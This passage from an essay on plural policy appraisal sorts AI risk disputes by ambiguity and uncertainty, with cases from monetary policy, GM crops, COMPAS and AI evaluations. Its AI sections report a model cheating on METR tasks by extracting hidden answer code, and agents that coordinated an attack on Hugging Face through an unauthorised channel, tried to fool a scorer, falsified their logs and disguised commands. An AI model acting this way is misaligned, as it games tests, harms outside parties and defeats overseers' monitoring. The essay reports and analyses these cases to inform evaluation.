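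Members also disagreed about which mistake would be easier to correct. Clare Lombardelli argued that the Bank had plenty of room to cut later, whereas reversing a cut would damage its credibility. Taylor wanted to cut as insurance against a slump, and argued that the Bank could still pause afterwards. A reader who saw only the vote would miss this disagreement, which was about how to act under uncertainty rather than about the forecast.

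In November, Bailey voted to hold, but wrote that he wanted to see whether coming data confirmed the slowdown in inflation. In December, after figures showed a sharp fall in inflation, Reuters reported another 5–4 vote, this time for a cut, with Bailey in the majority. Readers of his November paragraph could have made a good guess at that vote once the figures came out. In February 2026 he voted to hold again. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead*, he said his position would probably change if a forecast fall in inflation to the 2 per cent target looked sustainable.

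The committee's members disagreed openly but later largely agreed. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, reports that they voted 8–1 in November 2026 to raise the rate to 4 per cent, although only three of the nine had previously supported a rise.

The committee, however, has an easier task than most appraisers. The government sets the inflation target, so members agree on the aim and are mainly uncertain about how to reach it. They usually move one interest rate by a quarter of a point, and can move it back within months. They also make the decision themselves, by majority vote on a single proposition. Their experience is good evidence that people can publish their disagreements and still decide on time, but little evidence of what happens when people disagree about the aim.

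### The GM Science Review

Britain's review of GM crop science had to deal with that kind of disagreement. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, commissioned it in May 2002, and David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it. *The GM Science Review* (Dalton 2003) lists 26 panel members. They included Stirling and staff of Monsanto, Syngenta, a bird charity and an organic research centre.

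The panel applied the same six questions to each topic:

- What is the range of views, and how good is the evidence?
- Do scientists generally agree?
- Is the issue unique to GM crops?
- What are the gaps or uncertainties, and do they matter?
- What developments are likely?
- Where uncertainty remains, what could people do about it?

Other reviewers could use this list with few changes. The question about uniqueness is especially useful because it stops a panel from blaming a new technology for a problem that the existing one shares.

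BioWorld reported that the review covered 600 scientific papers and 17 topics. In its first report, in July 2003, the panel judged that the GM crops then on the market posed very low risks to human health and were very unlikely to invade the countryside. It found too little information to predict how herbicide-tolerant crops would affect weeds and the wildlife that depends on them. The panel saw no scientific reason to rule out all GM crops and recommended judging them case by case.

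Stirling recalls that this approach helped supporters and critics work together because neither side had to win outright. Press reports support him only in part. Ten days before publication, McCarthy (2003) reported in *Science review panel struggles to reach agreement on risks of GM technology* that the panel had worked well for eight months but was arguing over the short summary. Some members thought a draft by civil servants understated the risks and uncertainties described in the full report.

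They had reason to care about the summary, since few people read 300 pages. Times Higher Education's *Science review uncovers GM angst* (2003) quoted Carlo Leifert, a specialist in organic farming who had resigned from the panel because he felt the process was sending the message that there was nothing to worry about. The paper's editorial that week, *Many shades of grey in public picture of GM* (2003), said the question of whether GM food was safe "has been answered, and the answer is yes", but was more cautious about the environment. An open report can therefore become a closed one in its own summary or in a newspaper, and the best protection is to put the conditions in the same sentence as the finding.

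The government's decision followed the case-by-case pattern. In March 2004, after the field trial results came out, Beckett agreed in principle to the growing of one GM maize, with conditions, and opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape as they had been grown in the trials. Bayer withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The trials probably influenced Beckett more than the review did.

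Stirling wrote in 2010 that nobody had repeated the experiment. He also says the panel's minutes document covert attempts to damage his career, which suggests that plural advice can expose pressure on advisers without preventing it.

### Does it delay decisions?

The GM review took 14 months to produce its first report, and a critic could argue that this is too slow for a government in a hurry. But panels can also lose time by trying to agree. Stirling recalls committees on toxic substances spending hours negotiating one interpretation. He suggests they might have saved effort by writing down the different views and the reasons for them, though he has no timings to support this. The Monetary Policy Committee avoids such delays by voting on a fixed date.

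Dow, Klaes and Montagnoli (2009), who studied that committee, give a reason to take the objection seriously. They suggest that committees tend towards inaction when members hold confident but conflicting judgements, or when they all agree that high uncertainty clouds their judgement. This is a hypothesis, not a measured effect. If it is right, leaving the conflict out of the minutes would not speed up the committee, because its members would still disagree. But for a minister reading a report, a single recommendation might spare her a conflict that plural advice would bring to her attention.

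Appraisers can limit the delay by treating waiting as an option with its own cost. For the coastal town, let *q* be the probability that the sea rises fast. If we leave out the loss of the neighbourhood, raising the wall costs an average of £(60 + 50*q*) million and moving the homes costs £75 million. The two costs are equal when *q* is 0.3.

If the council knew in advance how fast the sea would rise, it would always pick the cheaper option and pay £(60 + 15*q*) million on average. At *q* = 0.3 this comes to £64.5 million instead of £75 million, a saving of £10.5 million. The saving is smaller at every other value of *q*. So if ten more years of patching and flooding would cost more than £10.5 million, a council that cares about average cost should decide now, even if nobody can agree on *q*.

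### Does it help people who manufacture doubt?

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Companies that want to delay regulation look for sentences in which scientists admit uncertainty, and plural advice contains more of them.

Stirling replies that single, definitive accounts of the science are the easiest to manipulate and that plural advice at least makes political pressure easier to see. He bases this on his own experience. His claim fits cases where a sponsor has only one conclusion to influence, but the argument over the GM review's summary suggests that people will also fight over the wording of a plural report.

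A better defence is to open up only the questions that are still unsettled. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The evidence was already so strong that no reasonable framing could make this a matter of opinion. People could still legitimately disagree about what governments should do, because they valued health, liberty and tax revenue differently. Appraisers would have informed that debate by reporting several views on taxes and bans, but giving equal space to the claim that smoking was harmless would have helped the tobacco companies cast doubt on the evidence.

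Appraisers can also describe uncertainty in both directions. If nobody knows how a chemical acts at low doses, they can say that it may be either more or less harmful than estimated. A lobbyist could still quote only half of that sentence, but readers could easily find the other half in the report.

### Do officials need one answer?

In Stirling's GM mapping project with Sue Mayer, the ranking of farming systems varied with each participant's framing. Stirling says a series of civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in practical policy-making. When he finally presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, he says she welcomed having several perspectives on a range of options. He concluded that some of the people around the minister were the obstacle, rather than the minister herself.

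Stirling was promoting the method, and Mowlam died in 2005, five years before he published the story. Besides, a minister can welcome an idea in a meeting without committing to it. The civil servants also had a reasonable point, because somebody has to draft the regulation, and an inspector cannot enforce three limits on the same pollutant.

The minister needs to see the alternatives before she decides. Officials can give her one recommendation for each aim and ask her to choose the aim, as they could with the cattle-feed additive, where each decision rule led to a different choice. Once she has chosen, everyone below her has a single instruction, including the inspector, who needs one answer.

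Readers may still look for a single number. The Bank of England's *Uncertainty in macroeconomic policy making* considers how to stop them from focusing on one or two features of a forecast and neglecting the rest. For years the Bank relied on fan charts, which show possible inflation as a band that widens into the future. Bernanke's review recommended dropping them, and the Bank's reports now include scenarios, each illustrating how interest rates might respond. A scenario is more useful than a shaded band to a business planning a loan, because it links a possible future to what the Bank might do.

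### Does showing uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments suggest that disclosing uncertainty about a number does little damage to trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) report five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when they read the verbal version.

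John Kerr and colleagues (2022) tested messages closer to policy advice in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. In two experiments, British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that included harms, benefits and uncertainties. Participants found the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. But those who read the persuasive message about nuclear power were more supportive of the technology. A sponsor who cares only about support would therefore have a reason to choose the persuasive message, even though readers trusted it less.

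Confident advice can also reduce trust later. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) had 328 British adults read an announcement about a new COVID-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or stated the uncertainties, and then told them that the vaccine worked less well than hoped. Trust fell more among those who had read the confident version.

Plural advice often reports disagreement between experts, and the evidence on that is less favourable. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges and probabilities rarely did harm, while reports of expert disagreement often had negative effects. Good conditional advice should explain why the experts disagree and what follows from each view, which those reports generally did not do. Researchers could test whether the explanation helps by giving one group the closed paragraph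 about the sea wall and another the open one, then telling both groups that the sea was rising fast.

### When to close down, and who should do it

Appraisers should sometimes give a single recommendation. When people agree on the aim and have good data, as with the city's road crossings, they only need to know which option works better. If one option performs best under every reasonable framing, the report should recommend it and list the framings in a sentence or two, so that readers can check whether an important one is missing.

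Emergencies are harder, because the people giving orders have no time to explain the alternatives and may have the wrong plan. Shaw and Scully (2023), in *The foundations of influencing policy and practice*, give the example of the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017. The standard advice in high-rise fires was for residents to stay in their flats, on the assumption that a fire would not spread beyond the flat where it started. This one spread up the outside of the building, but almost two hours passed before the advice changed to evacuation. The public inquiry concluded that commanders could and should have changed it much earlier, and that fewer people would probably have died if they had.

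A fire service cannot give residents conditional advice over the phone while a building burns, but it can decide beforehand which signs, such as fire spreading between floors, mean that commanders must abandon the usual instruction. The service then opens up the question during planning, and the commander closes it down during the fire. Emergency decisions that last for weeks also need a review date, or officials can keep using the emergency as a reason not to discuss alternatives.

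Britain's response to COVID-19 shows what goes wrong when nobody is clearly responsible for the final decision. Ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". Epidemiologists could estimate how a lockdown would affect infections, but they had no scientific way to weigh those infections against lost schooling, loneliness or bankruptcies. Shaw and Scully argue that the government selected from the science to justify its policies while claiming to follow it. They drew on 51 published sources, more than 1,500 hours of meetings and 22 interviews. The interviews were with local risk managers, so they are better evidence of how the slogan was received than of what ministers intended.

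The slogan "follow the science" was also bad for the advisers. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 inquiry in 2023 that it had become a "millstone round our necks". If ministers say a policy follows from the science alone, the public can blame the scientists when it fails, although the scientists had no authority to choose it.

The final decision should rest with people the public or parliament can hold to account for it. For interest rates, the government answers for the 2 per cent target and the committee answers for how it tries to meet it. For most technologies, the accountable person is a minister, who should publish which framing she adopted, why, and what would make her reconsider. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 imposes a limited duty of this kind by requiring a government to publish its reasons if it sets a carbon budget at a different level from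 the one its advisers recommend. With plural advice, a minister would have to give reasons whichever option she chose. Stirling expects decisions made this way to be more openly political, and regards that as more honest.

### When open advice leaves commitments unchanged

A minister can also publish the appraisers' report and carry on as before. McCarthy pointed out in 2003 that Tony Blair's government could ignore all its reviews of GM crops, since the European Union authorised the crops. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because people might spend years improving advice that has no influence on what gets built.

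Smallman (2017), in *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?*, looked for the influence of British public dialogues about subjects such as nanotechnology, stem cells and geoengineering. She used software to find groups of words that occur together in 18 dialogue reports, in expert reports on the same subjects and in the government's responses. Members of the public broadly supported new science but saw its risks and ethical problems as unpredictable and inseparable from it. Experts and policymakers thought more research could measure and manage those problems.

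She argues that this difference helps explain why the dialogues had little effect on policy. Officials who think in the experts' terms can easily respond to a request for more safety research, but have no obvious way to act on the view that some effects will remain unpredictable however much research they fund. The comparison is limited because the reports are summaries, not transcripts, and officials may write like experts without having based their decisions on the experts' advice. But earlier studies that she cites also found that public dialogues rarely influenced policy, or merely endorsed an approach that officials had already chosen.

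Chilvers and Kearnes (2019), in *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, blame part of the problem on organisers who think of participation as a single event at which a ready-made public gives its opinion before a decision. They want institutions to pay attention to the many other ways people take part, including protest, online debate and everyday use of technology. This would give a ministry a fuller picture but would not oblige it to act on what it learned.

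Stirling's later *From Sustainability to Transformation* (2014) addresses the objection more directly. It moves from "broadening out" appraisal to "opening up" commitments themselves. Stirling distinguishes threats that people treat as brief shocks from those they treat as lasting stresses, and controlling a threat from adapting to it. For example, coastal defences control the shock of a storm surge, while managed retreat from the coast adapts to the stress of a rising sea. He argues that powerful interests focus attention on controlling shocks because that lets them carry on with business as usual. In the invented town, landowners on the low ground might push for the higher wall whatever the oceanographers said.

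Stirling argues, for example, that large companies favour hybrid and genetically modified seed varieties partly because they can protect them as intellectual property or otherwise profit from the supply chain. They have less reason to invest in participatory breeding, in which farmers help to select new varieties. An appraisal might find that participatory breeding does best for poor farmers, yet no company would pay for it. The money would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from part of a public research budget reserved for options that do well under some reasonable framing but have no commercial sponsor.

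Stirling doesn't expect appraisal to overcome such interests on its own. In *Which Way?*, Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) observe that some of the largest changes of direction in science and technology came more from social movements than from orderly, evidence-based debate, citing the sewers of nineteenth-century cities as an example. London's history supports them, but evidence mattered there too. Edwin Chadwick published his report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population in 1842, and campaigners used it through years of official delay. Parliament funded London's main sewers only in the summer of 1858, when the smell of the Thames had become unbearable in the Houses of Parliament.

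## Which AI risk questions turn on ambiguity rather than probability

The phrase "AI risk" covers disputes that have little in common. A judge worries that a program rates black defendants unfairly, a health official worries that a chatbot will help somebody grow a dangerous virus, and a call-centre worker expects software to take her job. Appraisers can sort these disputes by asking whether the parties agree on the outcomes, whether agreed probabilities would end the dispute, and whether it would continue after the event. The answers matter for government spending, because better forecasts will do little to settle a dispute about values.

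### Whether a scoring system is fair

Some American courts use programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one of them, COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk did reoffend.

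*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right. It related four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend. The predictive value, *V*, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The miss rate, *M*, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk. The false positive rate, *F*, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk.

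*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

Suppose a program has a predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group and 30 per cent of the second reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| People rated high risk who do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
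| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | about 0.13 |

Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group as in the second. The court can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the groups unequal in another way. If it raises the second group's rate to 0.30 and keeps the miss rate the same, only half of the people rated high risk in that group will reoffend, compared with 70 per cent in the first. If it lowers the first group's rate to 0.13 and keeps the predictive value the same, the program will miss 350 reoffenders in that group instead of 150.

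In the Broward County data, the base rates of recidivism were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have equal predictive values and also equal error rates of both kinds. The data cover the two years after defendants received their scores, so ProPublica and Northpointe still disagreed when the outcomes were known. More accurate records would have improved both sides' estimates of these quantities but would not have settled which ones ought to be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

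The answer may also depend on how the court uses the score. If a high rating leads to a longer sentence, a false positive harms the defendant. If it leads to extra help with housing and work, a false negative may be the more serious mistake.

Some of the dispute is still about facts. Records of reoffending are mostly records of new arrests or charges, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its measured base rate is too high. Researchers can investigate this, and correcting for it could shrink the conflict, which would disappear if the true base rates were equal.

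Fairness in hiring mixes facts and values in a similar way. A common American rule of thumb treats a selection process as suspect if any group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this threshold comes from legal precedent and that no evidence shows it is better than 70 or 90 per cent. The paper treats the choice of threshold as an uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce. That is right if the threshold is meant to predict which employers will lose in court, since researchers could check it against past cases. But if it is meant to mark where a difference becomes unjust, somebody has to decide what counts as unjust before any data can help.

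Wilson and colleagues are more convincing about ordinary statistical uncertainty. Three-quarters of the evaluations they reviewed reported no estimate of variability. Suppose a program selects 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 0.85 times the men's, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.22. Testing more applicants would narrow that interval, whatever threshold people prefer.

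### Safe enough to release

A developer deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release needs something to compare it with. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, interviewed five people who manage AI risks at work. The chief data scientist at a medical device company told them that a device with a new kind of AI has no predecessor to measure it against, and so no accepted level of accuracy. The manufacturer has to devise its own test, and the regulator may then question whether the test is fair. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but any first-of-its-kind device will raise the same problem.

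Suppose a program that reads chest scans misses 6 tumours in every 100, while specialists at a teaching hospital miss 4 and an overworked doctor at a rural clinic misses 10. Two regulators who agree on these numbers can still make different decisions about the clinic if they ask different questions. One who asks whether the program is better than current practice will approve it for the clinic and refuse it for the hospital, but one who asks what is best for patients may tell the clinic to send its scans to the specialists.

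Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want the people who approve advanced AI systems to record how they framed the decision and why, alongside the argument that the system is safe. Critics can then challenge the framing, but the regulator still has to decide whether missing 6 tumours in 100 is acceptable.

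### Open model weights and lost jobs

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. If a company publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. The company cannot recall the copies.

People can agree on how likely a model is to cause harm and still disagree about whether to publish it. Suppose a security official and a science minister in a small country agree that publishing a powerful model would cause one extra serious cyberattack every ten years and save the country's universities £50 million a year. The minister might support publication because otherwise the universities would depend on a few foreign companies that could raise prices or withdraw access. The official might oppose it because the victims of the attack would get no say.

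Real disputes about open weights involve more uncertainty than this one, because nobody has such firm figures. If careful tests found that a model gave attackers almost nothing beyond what they could find online, many opponents would drop their objections. The open weights question is therefore a less clear case of ambiguity than fairness.

What counts as harm from job loss is ambiguous, whereas the number of jobs AI will replace is a question of probability. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 call-centre workers who each earned £25,000 a year, and its customers save £12 million a year. A year later, 800 of the workers have new jobs at £23,000 and 200 have no work. The first group earns £1.6 million a year less than before and the second £5 million less, a total of £6.6 million.

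Three people can use the same employment records and still disagree ten years later. An economist subtracts the workers' loss of £6.6 million from the customers' gain of £12 million and reports a benefit of £5.4 million. A trade unionist who thinks a pound matters twice as much to these workers as to the customers counts the loss as £13.2 million and reports net harm, as she would with any weight above about 1.8. A local councillor might ignore both totals and ask what happened to the town where most of the workers lived.

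### A measurement that depends on the scoring rule

Ambiguity can also affect a measurement that looks purely technical. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating.

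METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
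|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 12 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the tester leaves those attempts out. These tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

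METR's two intervals reflect uncertainty about the horizon once the tester has chosen a rule for scoring cheating, but not uncertainty about which rule to choose. A manager who wants working software might count cheating as failure, because a program that only passes its tests is useless to her. A security officer might count it as success, because he wants to know what the model can achieve when it ignores instructions. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so that choice isn't neutral either.

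The rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by Anthropic, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Anyone ranking the models by the 270-hour figure would first have to rescore Anthropic's models the same way.

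METR considers none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. The scoring rule greatly affected the measurement, but apparently not this conclusion, which METR based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions in response.

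Testers could remove much of this ambiguity by designing tasks on which cheating is impossible, because all three rules would then produce the same result. No new test could remove as much of the ambiguity in the case of the two groups of defendants, because their false positive rates would differ even if everyone trusted the data.

### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if a chatbot helped an untrained person make a dangerous virus. They disagree about whether it would help, and an experiment can test that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use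 the internet, and a random half could also use leading large language models with some safety filters switched off.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the results almost identical. The trial therefore gives no sign of a large effect, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

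Other results from the trial favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent) and got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks post hoc and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment.

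The trial ran from June to August 2025, so its models are now more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, since someone can get a good written answer and still contaminate the cells. But officials who saw only one of the studies would get a very different impression of the danger depending on which one they saw.

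The question mainly involves uncertainty. Repeated trials could move it towards risk, though each new generation of models makes earlier results less relevant. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and cautions that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory.

There is some ambiguity here too. Hong and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. The forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will enable experts to do dangerous work first. This dispute about which question to ask is much easier to resolve than one about fairness, because once the parties agree to study trained biologists, they can run another trial.

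### Conduct that was missing from the list

Trials work only for harms that somebody has thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack, which lasted several days, through a message board that nobody had authorised. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

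One of the three, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got badly wrong beforehand. She had expected a few agents acting separately, or perhaps one agent with several helpers. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found ways to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. She had assumed they wanted to steal the answers to their test, but most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions.

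This is good evidence of ignorance, but it needs some care because Cotra was describing her own expectations, formed before she had seen the details. Researchers had long discussed agents that cheat, escape from test environments or cooperate against their operators, so somebody had anticipated each part of the incident. The scale and the combination were the surprise. An appraiser who wrote "agents misbehave during tests" in June could have claimed in August to have foreseen everything, but a warning that general would not have helped anyone prepare.

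*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot list all the large-scale harms advanced AI might cause, and that this is a deeper problem than missing probabilities. The paper calls this problem "deep ambiguity", which corresponds to ignorance in Stirling's matrix. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism when the government asks them to estimate their losses from an imagined attack.

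Such an exercise can move a harm from ignorance to uncertainty, so people can plan for it. It cannot show how many harms remain unlisted. Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it seem more believable. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers should help.

Monitoring is harder here than it was for the ozone layer, because agents can tamper with the evidence. Cotra reports that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had disguised one command as another. METR had raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol in June, writing that if later models show much less misconduct, the reason may be that they have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean either that agents are misbehaving less or that they are hiding it better.

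Investigating an incident can reduce ignorance about the next one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out which safeguards were active, whether agents took steps to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

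### Catastrophe and the date of general AI

Forecasts of AI catastrophe involve all these difficulties. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger, and it published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

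The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point, based on the participants' own estimates.

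The two groups agreed more when the researchers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics then gave 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. Changing the question halved the gap between them, whereas near-term evidence was expected to reduce it by about a twentieth. Because the researchers changed both the list of harms and the period, we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. The study also predates the models of 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face, so the participants might give different answers today.

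Most of the remaining disagreement appears to be about how to reason without a record of past cases. The sceptics thought that large changes usually come slowly and that extraordinary claims need strong evidence, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what a very capable AI might do. Both groups were estimating the probability of the same event, so this is uncertainty in the strict sense. Values become more important when a government decides what to do. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, even a 0.12 per cent probability would amount to nearly 10 million expected deaths. Ministers might disagree about whether that justifies costly precautions when the probability is small and has so little evidence behind it.

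Definitions play a larger part in predicting when general AI will arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports an April and May survey of its expert panel. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that general AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone with a lower standard could fully agree with the panel about technical progress and still give a much earlier date.

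An earlier survey shows how much wording can matter. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the forecasts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap probably comes from how people respond to the wording, not from a real difference between the two events. By comparison, the experts and superforecasters of 2026, who shared one definition, were three years apart.

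Nobody has measured precisely how much of these disagreements comes from definitions, evidence or values. The surveys suggest that definitions account for much of the spread in forecast dates. Disagreement about catastrophe depends more on how people reason from limited evidence, and what they would do about it depends on their values.

### Would better forecasts end most of these disputes?

A forecaster might object that this sorting classes questions as ambiguous too soon, because people often claim to disagree about values when they expect different things to happen. The biology trial supports this view. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict its results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about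 five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. At first, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent. Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of answers became notably narrower. The trial seems to have brought people closer together, though some of the change may have been people moving towards the group, since they received the results and the forecasts together.

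Better prediction can also make a conflict of values less important. If the program that rates defendants had a predictive value of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1, its false positive rates would be 0.10 for one group and about 0.04 for the other. The gap would fall from 17 percentage points to about 6. The court would still have to choose between kinds of equality, but fewer people would suffer from its choice. Likewise, if every call-centre worker quickly found an equally good job, the economist and the unionist would have little to disagree about.

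The objection is therefore right about biology, and probably about much of the argument over open weights. It is weaker for catastrophe, where the participants expected one of the most useful pieces of near-term evidence to close only a twentieth of the gap. It fails for fairness, because the parties in the COMPAS dispute already had the outcome data. Forecasters also need an agreed question before they can improve their answers, and the choice of question can be the main point of dispute, as it is when people disagree about what "safe enough" means.

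Appraisers can test the objection before they pay for research. Parry and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change under various possible results of a future trial. An appraiser could likewise ask people how their decisions would change. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of open weights both say they would oppose publication if the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and accept it if AI made no difference. The trial could then settle their dispute. If neither would change position whatever the trial found, the money would be better spent on something else.

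| Question | Dominant state | Reason | What evidence would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a scoring system fair? | Ambiguity | The parties can agree on every error rate and still want different ones to be equal | Proof that the groups' true base rates are equal, or a much more accurate program |
| Is a system safe enough to release? | Ambiguity | The answer depends on the comparison and on who bears the errors | Trials against each alternative, if one system proves better in all of them |
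| Should companies publish model weights? | Ambiguity, with much uncertainty | People weigh misuse against dependence on a few companies | Tests of how much a model adds to what attackers can already do |
| What counts as harm from job loss? | Ambiguity | People weigh workers, customers and towns differently | Records showing that displaced workers soon find equally good jobs |
| What is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon? | Ambiguity within a measurement | The estimate runs from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the tester scores cheating | Results on long tasks where cheating is impossible |
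| Does AI help novices in a biology laboratory? | Uncertainty | People agree on the harm but have one large trial, with old models | Larger and repeated trials with current models |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe? | Mixed, mainly uncertainty | People reason differently when they have no record to go on | Tests of whether AI systems can escape human control, though people expect to change their minds only slightly |
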